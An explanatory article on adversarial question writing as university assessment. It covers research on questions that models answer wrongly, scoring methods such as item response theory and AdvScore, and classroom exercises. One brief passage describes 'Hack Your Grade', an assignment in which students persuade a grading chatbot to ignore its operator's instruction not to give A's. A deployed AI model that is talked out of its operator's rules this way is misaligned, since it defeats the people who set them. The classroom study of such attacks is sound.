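# Adversarial question writing by students as university assessment

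## What the exercise is and where it came from

Adversarial question writing is a university assignment in which students write questions that a language model answers wrongly, then explain the right answers. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Some teachers set a similar task in which students work out what a model lacks and supply it.

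In an invented example from a first-year chemistry course, nitrogen and hydrogen react to form ammonia and reach equilibrium in a cylinder with a freely moving piston. A student asks a model which way the equilibrium shifts if someone pumps in argon while pressure and temperature stay constant. The model's answer is that nothing changes, because argon is inert. The student marks this wrong and explains that the rule about inert gases holds for a rigid vessel. Here the piston rises, the reacting gases spread into a larger volume, and the equilibrium shifts towards nitrogen and hydrogen, the side with more molecules (four for every two of ammonia).

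The student has written an adversarial question, one that a model answers wrongly but informed people can answer correctly. The answer key is the answer that the question's author considers correct. If the student had forgotten to mention the piston or the constant pressure, "nothing changes" would have been a fair reply. Counting it as an error would have been a false failure, a case where the key is wrong or the question is unclear.

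### Three forms of the exercise

Finding a real failure means taking a model as its developer released it and searching for something it gets wrong, as the chemistry student did. Even a student who understands the course well may find nothing.

Diagnosing a deliberate gap removes that risk. The teacher withholds a piece of course knowledge from the model, or distorts it, and students question the model until they can identify the gap. The teacher knows the right diagnosis in advance, which also makes the marking easier.

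In one version of the exercise, the student receives a problem that a model cannot solve alone and refines instructions until the model succeeds. The emphasis is on correcting the model's failure. *Learning by Teaching* (Yang, Pujara and Li, 2025) describes a City University of New York course that uses this approach. The exercise usually also needs a deliberate gap in the model's abilities, because the student has nothing to teach a model that can already solve the problem.

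All three forms differ from attacks on a model's safeguards, the training and rules meant to stop it from doing what its developer or operator forbids. Brinnae Bent of Duke University described an assignment based on such attacks, "Hack Your Grade", in an interview with OpenAI. Students persuade a grading chatbot to ignore its instruction not to give A's, and there is no answer key.

### Questions written against a live model

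To get better tests, machine learning researchers had people write adversarial questions years before ChatGPT appeared. Programs were scoring well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys used to compare models, but some of those scores came from relying on shallow cues.

For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) worked with writers for Quizbowl, a quiz competition for schools and universities. A Quizbowl question starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Ordinary questions contain many shortcuts for a computer. For example, the word "martensite" appears only in questions whose answer is steel. So the researchers built a page that updated a program's top five guesses as a writer typed a question, and highlighted the words that had most influenced the guess.

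Their worked example has Johannes Brahms as its answer. The writer's first clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the program immediately guesses Brahms. The writer sees that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms and replaces it with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The program now guesses Chopin. A later clue, "Variations on a Theme", gives the answer away again, so the writer translates the title into German.

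Working this way, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. To check that people could still answer them, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 ordinary championship questions and read them all to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be chance, and they buzzed in earlier on the adversarial ones. A program that no writer had targeted got 54.1% of ordinary questions right but only 32.4% of those from the first round of writing. Questions written against a search-based program were also harder for neural networks, but questions written against a neural network had little effect on the search-based program, so a student who beats one model has not necessarily found a question that is hard for others.

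In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran the same contest on a larger scale with paid online workers. A worker read a passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer in the text. A model then answered the question. If its answer shared enough words with the highlighted one (a score above 40% on a standard measure of overlap), it counted as correct and the worker had to try again. The researchers kept only the questions that the model got wrong, and ran the procedure with three models of increasing strength.

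The workers beat the weakest model on 59.4% of attempts, the middle one on 47.1% and the strongest on 44.0%. Their questions also became harder for people. Bartolo and colleagues gave questions from each set to three other people and counted a question as answerable if at least one of them matched the original answer. By this measure, 87.95% of questions written against the weakest model were answerable, compared with 82.63% of those written against the strongest. I think teachers should worry most about this finding, because a stronger model makes the student's job harder and also leads the student towards questions that fewer classmates could answer.

 

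Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) then built *Dynabench*, an open-source, browser-based platform where people look for examples that a model gets wrong but another person would get right. They argued that models soon reach outstanding scores on fixed benchmarks but still fail on simple challenge examples. Language models have since become harder for writers to defeat, as Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) already found in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*.

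These projects measured questions and models. The writers were mostly trivia enthusiasts and paid workers, and whether they learned anything was beside the point.

### Learning by teaching

The argument that students benefit from the exercise comes from education research. In *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect*, Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009) studied a program called Betty's Brain, in which a pupil teaches an animated character by drawing a map of causes and effects, such as "heat release" decreasing "body temperature". When the pupil asks what happens to body temperature if blood flow to the skin increases, the program follows the links on the map, highlighting each in turn. Its answers always follow logically from the map, so the pupil can trace a wrong answer to a wrong or missing link.

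In their first study, eighth-graders learned biology with identical software, but some believed that the character was their pupil and the others believed that they were learning for themselves. Those who thought they were teaching spent more time on reading and other learning activities and learned more, with the largest benefits among low achievers. In a second study, fifth-graders thought aloud as they worked. Those who had a pupil to teach again spent more time on learning, and they were more willing to acknowledge errors.

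Chase and colleagues gave the name protégé effect to students trying harder to learn for their pupil than for themselves. Stanford University describes a broader version, in which people who learn in order to teach also reason better and understand more. The 2009 studies are weaker support for the broader version because they lasted only one to three hours, and the researchers expected little difference in learning over so short a time. For evidence of better learning, they pointed to earlier work, including a two-month study of river ecology. In that study, fifth-graders who taught Betty drew more accurate maps than children who used much the same software with the character recast as a mentor. They did so again in a later unit on land ecology, when neither group was still using its assigned version.

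Yang and colleagues base their course on the 2009 studies and on Roscoe and Chi's 2007 research. They argue that preparing to teach, explaining and clearing up someone else's confusion make people organise what they know and notice what they don't. That is plausible for university students too, but a language model is very different from Betty's Brain. Betty's Brain answers from the pupil's own map, so every error is informative about the pupil. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of textbook material, so its right answers may have nothing to do with the student's teaching, and its wrong ones may have causes the student cannot see.

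### Why teachers turned to it

Chatbots could do much of the homework. Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested this at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* They collected 5,579 questions from the exams, assignments and exercise sessions of 50 courses. In late 2023, they put each question to GPT-4, then widely regarded as the best public model, using eight prompting strategies. One asked for the answer directly, another asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and another had the model criticise its own earlier answer.

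GPT-4 answered 65.8% of the questions correctly on average, based on the most common result across the eight strategies. At least one strategy gave a correct answer for 85.1% of the questions. The lower figure represents a student who knows nothing about the subject and submits whatever answer comes up most often, while the higher figure represents one who can recognise a good answer but not produce one.

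Both figures are approximate. The researchers left out questions that depended on diagrams or graphs, which probably raised the model's scores, and GPT-4 itself graded the open answers, slightly more generously than human graders did. Still, the implication for teachers was fairly clear, and simply setting harder questions was a poor solution, because GPT-4 tended to do badly where students also did badly. The exceptions were some problems, typically mathematical derivations and long computations, on which students did reasonably well and the model struggled. Borges and colleagues recommended designing assessments that are adversarial to AI and still fair to students, and an adversarial assignment asks students to find problems of this sort.

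An ordinary undergraduate question now rarely defeats a leading model. In the closest 2026 successor to the EPFL study, *WIP: Low Effort, High Grades?*, Chen, Eggl and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 real assignments from three undergraduate engineering courses, often as plain screenshots. The best model, GPT-5-Thinking, scored 98.47%, and the weakest scored 93.08%. For half of the assignments, a teaching assistant graded the models' answers mixed in with those of real students, without knowing which were which. The sample is tiny and leans towards programming, so the difference between the EPFL study's 65.8% and this study's 98.47% doesn't reliably measure improvement. Other evidence does suggest that models have improved, however. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on the assignments of a Python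 course at every level of difficulty. On medium and hard game theory questions, earlier models did worse, and accuracy rose with each step up in capability. A committee at MIT (2026) concluded in August that AI can produce credible solutions to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum". This is a judgement by people who set such assignments, not a test result.

Open-ended work gives students a little more room to find a model's failures. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested three models on 615 questions from business-school cases and graded the answers against the instructors' own solutions. The two best models earned 88.4% and 87.2% of the available credit, but each covered every expected point on only about half of the questions. Fewer than 7% of the questions defeated all three models. A student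 could therefore often catch a model leaving something out, though an omission is a much smaller failure than a wrong answer.

Long technical problems were a better source of questions that models get wrong, at least early in the year. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Final Exam*, assembled 449 problems from real university courses, had experts remove the easy ones, and gave credit only when every required value was right. In February the best model scored 59.69%. The models could often complete a single step when the researchers posed it separately, but made mistakes over a full derivation. Newer models have come out since, so the score is more useful for showing where models failed than for estimating how well they do now.

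The most direct evidence comes from students. In *AcademiClaw*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) borrowed Dynabench's approach and invited undergraduates to submit tasks from their own coursework, research and competitions on which they had seen at least one mainstream AI agent fail or need extensive help. (An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run programs, edit files and search the web.) The students sent in 230 tasks, and 80 survived expert review. The best of six leading models passed 55% of those in the spring of 2026. So undergraduates could still find real failures, but with tasks far larger than a question about argon and a piston. An agent worked on each task for nearly 12 minutes and used its tools 33 times on average.

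## What makes an adversarial question good

A bad question can defeat a model as easily as a clever one can. In *how to stump a computer*, a University of Maryland group's guide for question writers, a teacher recalls asking a class to write questions that computers couldn't answer. The students succeeded, but many of their questions were so vague that people couldn't answer them either.

The guide takes its examples of bad questions from a German board game. One question is which literary genre mixes real and magical worlds. The official answer is fairy tales, but fantasy and magical realism also fit. Another is what colour a flamingo's feathers are. The official answer is pink, but newly hatched flamingos are not pink. If a student used one of these questions, a model could give a reasonable answer that the student would wrongly record as a failure. The usual fix is to add a detail that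 fits only one answer. For example, the game includes a question about Columbus's most famous ship, which is a matter of opinion. The guide suggests asking instead which of his ships supplied the timber for a fort in northern Haiti.

A good question may be very hard to answer, but someone who knows all the relevant facts should be able to confirm the right answer quickly. The guide describes a question about a series whose stars had previously played an SS officer and a spy, with *The Diplomat* as the intended answer. Even someone who has watched everything would have to check every actor who ever played an SS officer or a spy to be sure. A better version describes particular scenes from the two actors' earlier series. This is still difficult, but anyone who remembers the scenes can confirm the answer at once. When the teacher explained this, some students just added more vague clues. That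 narrows down the answer in principle, but it turns the question into a long search, which suits computers better than people.

The argon question passes this test, because a chemist can derive the answer and check it.

In 2024, students in a Maryland computational linguistics course could write 50 adversarial questions as their project, according to a copy of the brief that Nuran, Joshua and Robert posted online. They had to cite sources for each answer and explain why the question would be difficult for computers. One of the five parts of the grade depended on whether people answered the questions much more accurately than computers did, so a question that neither could answer didn't help with that part.

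### Skill, difficulty and discriminability

A teacher can't tell a hard question from an unclear one by its success rate alone. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) compares "Who founded Tbilisi?" with "What is a capital of Georgia?", which has two right answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta. If half of the people who try each question match the answer key, those who get the first right will mostly be the people who know more history, while success on the second depends on whether the answerer happened to think of the same Georgia as the question's writer. The teacher therefore needs to know who got each question right as well as how many did.

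Item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing, uses exactly this information. In the version that the Maryland group uses, each answerer has a skill, β, and each question has a difficulty, θ, and a discriminability, γ. The probability P that the answerer gets the question right is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(β − θ)))

When skill equals difficulty, P is 50%. As skill rises above difficulty, P rises too, and γ controls how fast.

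On a question with difficulty θ = 0 and discrimination γ = 1, a skilled answerer (β = 0.8) has a 69% chance of answering correctly and a weak one (β = −0.8) has a 31% chance. If γ = 0.1, the chances are 52% and 48%, so a right answer is almost no evidence of skill.

A program estimates β, θ and γ by finding the values that best explain a table of who answered which question correctly. If the answerers who do well on other questions get a question right and the rest get it wrong, the program gives it a high γ. If success on the question has little to do with success on the others, as with the capital of Georgia, γ ends up near zero. When everyone gets a question wrong, the table provides little information about its quality, because an excellent question and a broken one produce the same row of wrong answers.

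The symbols vary between papers. *AUDITA* (2026), which applies the same model to people and AI systems answering questions about audio, uses θ for skill.

### The Maryland competition

Sung and colleagues used item response theory to judge adversarial questions that people wrote in 2023. Each writer chose a Wikipedia page as the answer. As they typed a question, the screen showed the passages that search programs retrieved and the answers of two small language models, DistilBERT and T5. When a system missed the intended answer, the screen labeled it as fooled. The researchers left out ChatGPT because it was too slow, though they knew writers were consulting it anyway.

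Twelve writing teams produced 399 questions. After editing, the researchers used 184 of them in a competition between eight human teams of trivia enthusiasts and college students and four machines: DistilBERT, T5, ChatGPT and a search-based system.

| | No machine was right | At least one machine was right |
|---|---|---|
| **No human team was right** | 73 | 8 |
| **At least one human team was right** | 90 | 13 |

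Of the 184 questions, 163 stumped every machine, so the authors did extremely well if judged only by machine failures. But 73 of those 163 also stumped every human team. Some of the 73 may have been fair questions that were too hard for these eight teams, but the competition can't show which ones because nobody answered any of them correctly.

The counts should also be treated with some caution, because the table leaves at most 21 questions (11%) that any machine could have answered, yet Sung and colleagues put ChatGPT's accuracy at 40%. The two figures can't describe the same questions marked in the same way.

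The most relevant result for teachers is that 57% of the questions in sets by trivia experts were acceptable, compared with 38% in sets by college students. A typical unacceptable question asked for the film about one of the "most popular" and "well-known" icons in video games, which leaves the answerer to guess whose opinion counts. This was not an experiment on training, and the experts may have differed from the students in many ways. Still, most of the students' questions were unusable, even though the students were volunteers with a purpose-built tool and a competition to win.

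Even a careful author can write a flawed question. One of the paper's examples of a good question asks for a post-apocalyptic film about class struggle on a train, by a Korean director who did not direct *Parasite*. The obvious match is *Snowpiercer*, but its director also made *Parasite*. If the intended answer is *Train to Busan*, a zombie film, the description fits even worse, because that film fails several conditions, not just one.

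Sung and colleagues found that questions with high difficulty and low discriminability tended to be vague. One asked only about a line in a 1987 song that rhymes with "ketchup". Low discriminability alone is a weaker sign of vagueness, because easy questions can have it too. For example, a question about who turned men to stone with a glance (Medusa) had a discriminability (γ) of only 0.003.

The highest γ in the competition was only 0.193, for a question in which answerers had to name the English city where a television quiz was filmed and a test for machine intelligence was proposed (Manchester). Since the researchers confined skill and difficulty to values between −1 and 1, a γ of 0.193 means that even the best possible answerer would have only a 60% chance on the easiest question. That can't be true of a competition in which nobody answered dozens of the questions correctly. The estimates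 may rank the questions usefully, but they are poor predictions of who would answer which questions correctly.

With that limit in mind, the researchers labelled the tactics in each question and compared them with its discriminability. Four appeared often in questions with high values:

- combining familiar clues, as in the Manchester question
- specialist knowledge
- references to a time or event that the model might not know about
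- extra information that the answerer doesn't need

Logic and calculation appeared at every level of discriminability. The evidence on specialist knowledge is contradictory, because an appendix lists it as both more common and less common in highly discriminating questions.

These tactics worked against 2023 models, and some exploited weaknesses that are easy to fix. For instance, ChatGPT named Brad Pitt as the actor who slapped someone at an awards show. When the researchers gave it a retrieved passage about the 2022 Academy Awards, it changed its answer to Will Smith. A model that can search the web would find such a passage itself.

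### How the study scored its authors

The Maryland researchers wanted to reward authors for good questions, so they combined three measurements of each author's set:

Score = number of questions × (margin + discriminability + spread) / 3

The margin is the average gap between how difficult the questions are for people and for machines. Discriminability is the average γ. Spread measures how much the questions vary in difficulty for people, and a wide spread means a set has questions for both beginners and experts. The researchers rescaled each measurement so that the average author scored zero.

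The margin is an absolute difference, so it doesn't distinguish questions that are harder for machines from questions that are harder for people. A question with a difficulty of −0.5 for people and 0.5 for machines has a margin of 1, and so does a question with those numbers reversed. The researchers estimated that 13% of the competition's questions stumped only people. One asked which early design of an Adidas shoe had a name connected with outer space (Moonrock). A student could exploit the rule by asking for obscure facts that a search program finds instantly. Subtracting the human difficulty from the machine difficulty and keeping the sign would close this loophole.

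The meaning of the gap is also unclear. If zero represents a question of average difficulty for people on one scale and for machines on the other, the two numbers can't be compared directly. A question could then show no gap even though people answered it correctly far more often than machines did.

Spread can reward bad questions too. Suppose five questions have human difficulties of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The study's measure, the median distance from the median, gives a spread of 0.1. If the author replaces the second and fifth with unanswerable questions of difficulty 0.9, the spread triples to 0.3.

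Multiplying by the number of questions also penalizes below-average authors for writing more questions of the same quality, because the average author scores zero and their scores are negative. That might be acceptable in a competition, but in a course it would mean grading on a curve and giving the weakest students a reason to submit fewer questions.

### AdvScore

The group's later measure, AdvScore, fixes several of these faults. Sung and colleagues fit item response theory to people and models together, so each question has a single difficulty on a common scale. They then take the average skill of the people who are above average for people, and the average skill of the models that are above average for models. The formula for P gives each group's chance of answering the question. The margin, μ, is the people's chance minus the models' chance, and it is negative when the models are more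 likely to be right. The full score is

AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

Here κ is a bonus for discriminability, defined using the area under a curve that shows how much a question reveals about answerers at each skill level. That area equals γ, so κ = 1 − exp(−γ). The last term, δ, is a discount for disagreement among the most skilled people.

In the earlier example, let the skilled people have β = 0.8 and the skilled models β = −0.8, with θ = 0 and no disagreement. If γ = 1, the margin is 0.38 and AdvScore is 0.62. If γ = 0.1, the margin and the score are both about 0.04. If the models are the more skilled group and γ = 1, the score is −0.62. Discriminability can no longer raise the score of a question with no margin, because it multiplies the margin instead of adding to it. Spread is no longer in the formula, so it can't raise the scores of unanswerable questions.

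AdvScore can also compare collections of questions. The Maryland questions, reduced to 182 by further filtering, averaged 0.31 against ten models released by 2024. The Quizbowl questions from 2018 averaged 0.13. Two other collections had negative scores, −0.07 for a set of claims to check and −0.21 for *Bamboogle*, a set of general-knowledge questions that require two steps. The older Quizbowl questions had scored highest against the models of 2020, then lost much of their advantage as models improved. Because a score depends on the models tested as well as the question, a teacher who used one for marking would have to say in advance which models counted.

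In their earlier study, the researchers presented a question about the Gilbert Islands as the best example of one that was hard only for machines. The question was which islands a German admiral named after an English captain, and not after the librettist of *HMS Pinafore* or the announcer of *Jeopardy!*, who share the captain's surname, Gilbert. Humans answered correctly a third of the time, and models a tenth of the time. Yet the question's AdvScore was only 0.051, the lowest in the collection, mainly because answering it correctly had relatively little to do with skill.

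AdvScore is less reliable as a detector of ambiguity. One question asks for the colour of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. The expected answer is orange, which 67% of human answers and 8% of model answers matched, but the painted sky has several colours. The researchers attribute the question's modest score of 0.188 to disagreement among skilled people, although its δ of 0.106 lowers the score by only about a tenth. In the formula, δ measures how much the *predicted* success rates of skilled people vary. If γ is close to zero, the prediction is about 50% for everyone, so δ is also close to zero, however ambiguous the question is. Most ambiguous questions are caught by their low discriminability instead. Editors and players caught the rest by reading the questions and flagging unclear ones.

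AdvScore is also a problem for a teacher who wants to mark a single question, because the formula uses the same two group skills throughout a collection. If people are the more skilled group overall, it predicts that they will do better on every question, so every score is positive. A question that only people failed should get a negative score, but it would get one near zero, because results that contradict the overall pattern only push γ down. The reverse happened in *Bamboogle*, where models were stronger overall. About 32% of people and 17% of models could name the father of the father of observational astronomy (Vincenzo Galilei), yet the question scored −0.340. For one student's question, the plain difference in success rates is a useful check on AdvScore.

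The researchers also looked for features associated with high scores in the Maryland collection. Common-sense knowledge and everyday-life topics ranked highest. One question asks what play remains after taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Both are among the Seven Sisters, a group of American women's colleges, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. This is an attractive model for a course question because each step is easy to check once someone has seen it. But only eight of the 182 questions relied on common sense and only 11 were about everyday life, which is too few to recommend writing questions this way.

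### Why people have to answer the questions

All of this requires people to answer questions. For the Maryland collection, the researchers gathered 1,839 responses from 172 people. A classroom study from September 2026 suggests that asking a model how difficult each question is doesn't work, though it would be much easier.

In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) had two small language models write multiple-choice questions for data science courses at Drexel University and label each one easy, medium or hard. Over ten weeks, 54 students gave 7,888 answers to 311 of the questions. The correlation between a question's label and the share of students who got it wrong was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The "hard" questions were longer and contained more numbers, but students did not find them noticeably harder.

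The labels would probably look somewhat better on a harder test. Everyone answered about 70% of the study's questions correctly, which left little variation in difficulty to predict. Larger models might also do better, and a model may judge other people's questions differently from its own. Even so, a teacher has no reason to trust such a label without checking it against students' answers.

A teacher cannot assume that a question models fail is also hard for students. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates difficulty from models' answers and compares it with several human ratings, including experts' judgements of whether a question is easy, medium or hard. Most of the correlations were weak. Models from several families failed some questions that people rated easy, which are the kind an adversarial author is looking for. However, the ratings were opinions,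 and experts can misjudge what students will find difficult.

At EPFL, however, GPT-4 tended to do badly where students did badly. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When the models answered wrongly, the smallest chose the students' most common wrong answer about 51% of the time and larger ones up to 59%, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. But the models' preferences among wrong options correlated only moderately with the students' choices, at 0.28 to 0.37 by the more favourable of two methods. A model's mistakes can therefore help a question writer guess what will mislead people, but they can't show whether people will get the question right.

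A class of 30 is too small for a dependable item response analysis. An and Wang suggest starting with simpler statistics and moving to item response theory as more answers accumulate. One simple method is to split the class by results on other questions. If eight of the ten strongest students and three of the ten weakest get a question right, it is answerable and appears to test knowledge. If five in each group get it right, the student who wrote it should check it for ambiguity. Ten students per group is a small sample, so a poor result is a better reason to reread the question than to give it a low mark.

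Whether a question is fair also depends on who is expected to answer it. QANTA, a human and AI quiz competition with ties to the Maryland group, asked its 2026 authors for questions that are adversarial for AI but solvable by expert humans. In a course, the experts are people who have studied the material, such as classmates and teaching assistants, so a chemistry question can be fair even if a history student can't answer it.

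Those people should work without a model's help, since its suggestions can change their answers. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* reports that, on a question whose answer was Luxembourg City, teams that had been discussing Luxembourg moved towards Bonn or Brussels after AI systems suggested those cities. If classmates are misled in the same way, the question will look too hard for people when the model's mistake caused their wrong answers.

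## How students look for what a model does not know

A student who tries to write a question that a current model gets wrong should expect most attempts to fail. Professionals find it hard too. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), an experiment with exercises on proving that programs work, reports that it was challenging to design problems resistant to language models, even with established advice. The student therefore needs a procedure in which a failed attempt helps with the next.

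### The search, step by step

The student starts with an idea from the course that they understand well enough to write an answer key without help. They then guess why a model might get a question about it wrong. For example, a familiar formula might not apply, or the answer might depend on reading a figure closely. The student can also base guesses on the tactics from the Maryland competition. The student writes the question and the key before showing the question to a model, so that the model's answer can't influence the key.

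Here is an invented example from an ecology course. The idea is mark and recapture, a way of estimating how many animals live somewhere. The student guesses that a model will apply the standard formula even if the population has changed between the two catches. The first version doesn't test the guess yet:

> A biologist tags 50 fish in a lake. A week later, 12 of the 60 fish in a new catch have tags. Estimate the number of fish in the lake.

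The correct answer is 250. One fifth of the new catch has tags, so the 50 tagged fish should be about one fifth of the population. This is a textbook exercise, so the student can expect a model to get it right.

In the first revision, the student adds that disease killed a fifth of the fish between the two catches and changes the answer key to 200. If a model still answers 250, that doesn't show a gap in its knowledge, because the question doesn't specify the day and 250 is the right estimate for the day of the tagging. The question also doesn't specify which fish died. If all 50 tagged fish survived, 250 is the right estimate for the day of the second catch too.

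The second revision closes both gaps:

> A biologist tags 50 fish in a lake. Over the next week, disease kills a fifth of the tagged fish and a fifth of the untagged fish. No fish hatch, arrive or leave, and no tags fall off. In a new catch of 60 fish, 12 have tags. Estimate the number of fish in the lake just before the new catch.

Now 40 tagged fish remain, about a fifth of the population, so the correct answer is 200. A current model may well get this right, in which case the student has a fair question but no failure, and needs a new guess about what the model does not know. If the model gets it wrong, the student can use the first version as a control. A model that answers only the first version correctly probably has trouble with the disease rather than the arithmetic.

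One run of a question is not enough, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, a single run will miss the failure 80% of the time, while five runs have a 67% chance of catching it. A single run can also make a rare error look like a consistent one, which is easier to overlook. If a student tries 20 questions once each, and the model gets each wrong only 5% of the time, the student has a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, and will probably pick that question to submit. So the run that led the student to choose a question shouldn't count as evidence. The student should run the question several more times, each in a new conversation, and report how many of those runs failed.

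The record should include the exact wording of every version, the reason for each change, every answer, the date, the model's name and version, and the settings, which can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games when it carried forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Students should also note whether the model could search the web or run programs. *Let AI Take Your Exams* (Anand, 2026) describes a workshop at IIT Madras where Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved a test exam in the background from a two-word prompt.

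### The George Mason midterm

The fullest account of students looking for what a model does not know comes from George Mason University in Virginia. In autumn 2025, 40 students took the first run of a general AI course open to all disciplines, with no science background required. For the midterm, teams wrote questions to test whether free chatbots can reason. The instructor, Amarda Shehu, published the results with the students as co-authors in *Can Consumer Chatbots Reason?* (Shehu, Ababu and colleagues, 2025).

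Each team had to find ten tasks that would challenge the chatbots beyond familiar examples. The instructions offered six categories:

- completing a pattern
- applying transformation rules, such as a series of edits to a word
- spatial and visual reasoning
- counting and quantities
- relations and logic
- analogies

The teams gave the same prompts to four chatbots, from OpenAI, xAI (Grok), Anthropic (Claude) and Perplexity. They recorded each answer and its explanation, asking for an explanation if the chatbot gave none. They scored each chatbot separately on correct answers and on explanation validity, meaning whether the stated reasoning was sound, followed the rules in the prompt and supported the answer. Teams did some of this work in class, where Shehu could tell them when a prompt was too familiar or when an apparent failure came from unclear wording.

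| Chatbot | Teams | Correct answers, average | Correct answers, range across teams | Valid explanations, average | Valid explanations, range across teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 87.0% | 60–100% | 80.0% | 60–100% |
| Claude | 9 | 85.6% | 60–100% | 80.0% | 40–100% |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 84.0% | 50–100% | 75.0% | 50–100% |
| Perplexity | 10 | 76.5% | 40–100% | 68.0% | 30–100% |

These figures come from the paper's main results. The abstract gives slightly different ones, based on eight teams, 80 prompts and 320 responses: 86.2% correct for GPT-5, 83.8% for Claude, 82.5% for Grok and 73.1% for Perplexity. Shehu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the team scores they list reproduce all of the abstract's averages if two teams are left out: Team One, which tested Google's Gemini in place of Claude, and EduVerse Squad. This report uses the larger set because it includes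 more of the students' work. An eleventh submission has no explanation scores, so neither set includes it.

Even with free chatbots, GPT-5 got only about one in eight of the students' questions wrong. These results can't be used to rank the chatbots, however, because each team wrote its own questions and judged the answers in its own way. The best and worst chatbots were 10.5 percentage points apart, but the gap between teams was much larger. Error…Data Not Found recorded an average of 57.5% correct across its four chatbots, while Byte Me and EduVerse Squad each recorded 97.5%. Each team used only ten prompts, so one disputed answer could change a chatbot's score for that team by ten percentage points.

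Some of the prompts were too easy to reveal much, such as "Hand : glove :: foot : ?". Others had no single right answer. In one, a dot starts in the top left of a 3 × 3 grid and moves one cell to the right four times, and the model has to give its final position. The dot reaches the edge after two moves, and the prompt doesn't specify whether it then stops, wraps around or drops to the next row. Another prompt was to name the next country reached when heading due east from Nashville. Following the line of latitude leads to southern Spain, but a straight path that starts due east drifts south and reaches West Africa.

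The students also didn't control which model they were using. Free chatbots can change from one day to the next, and some remember earlier conversations or search the web by default. The paper calls Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 in one place and Claude 4 in another. One team found that accuracy fell as it entered more prompts, particularly with ChatGPT and Perplexity. The lengthening conversation may have caused this, or the later prompts may have been harder.

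### Where students and teachers found failures

The George Mason teams agreed fairly well about where the chatbots struggled. The chatbots had little trouble with short arithmetic and simple patterns, but more with tasks involving movement, rotation or reflection and with transformations that took several steps. One multi-step prompt asked for the word "smile" with a "p" inserted before each vowel and every consonant doubled, which gives "ssmmpillpe". About half of the chatbots one team tested failed an emoji puzzle. The overall pattern comes from the teams' own reports, since Shehu and colleagues don't give scores by category. The spatial category also included ambiguous prompts, like the one about the dot.

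In the "Cheat-a-thon", a contest at Penn State earlier in 2025, teachers wrote the questions and students tried to get AI to answer them correctly. According to Penn State's *Competition shows not all exam questions can be correctly answered using AI*, 37 teachers from ten institutions submitted 66 questions from their exams or assignments, and 33 students sent in 451 answers. The students could use any generative AI tools but no other internet resources. This is a harder test of a question than the one at George Mason, because the model has to fail even when a person is trying to help it.

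Many of the questions failed to stump AI. Students interviewed for GovTech's *Penn State's 'Cheat-a-Thon' Pinpoints Strengths, Weaknesses of AI* estimated that simply pasting a question into an AI tool produced a reasonable answer about half the time. Bryan Shabroski, one of the two first-place winners, spent five minutes writing a program that sent each question to Claude, asked Claude to check the answer and saved the result. He had to answer only five of the 66 questions by hand.

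The questions that lasted longest were often about engineering or relied on pictures. Three of the five teachers who won prizes for the hardest questions taught engineering, and the other two taught physics and statistics. Models often misread numbers on graphs. They did better when students described a graph in words, so they could often do the reasoning once someone had read the figure for them. They also struggled with the nine-dots puzzle, where the solver must join a three-by-three grid of dots with four straight lines drawn without lifting the pen, some of which must extend beyond the grid.

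The two exercises agree about spatial and visual material, and both found that models were less reliable on questions that took several steps. However, neither published accuracy by question type, and the Penn State evidence comes largely from interviews with a few winners. Penn State quotes one winning teacher, the civil engineer Vikash Gayah, as expecting models to catch up "in the very near future."

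### Searching for the right wording

Some teachers have also tried to find hard questions by changing the wording. In *Towards Mitigating ChatGPT's Negative Impact on Education* (2023), Elsayed automated this with eight exam questions from a data structures course at UNSW Canberra in Australia. He used verbs such as "list", "contrast" and "design" from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that runs from remembering to creating.

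His program started with 20 random sets of up to three verbs. For each set, it prompted GPT-3 to rephrase the exam question using those verbs, answer the new question and give a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program favoured sets with low confidence, mixed them together, made some random changes and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. It did this three times for each question. Average confidence fell from about 0.93 for the original questions to 0.45 for the best rewordings, and on two questions it fell to zero.

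Elsayed then checked the answers to the reworded questions and found most of them wrong or incomplete. But he doesn't report the same check for the original questions, so the rewording may not have caused the errors. In one case, GPT-3 wrote code that was about 90% correct, and he marked the answer incorrect because it didn't "design or analyze" the code as the new verbs required. The drop in confidence is weak evidence too. GPT-3's stated confidence can vary from run to run, and the program picked the lowest of several hundred values, so it would have found some low ones even if the verbs made no difference.

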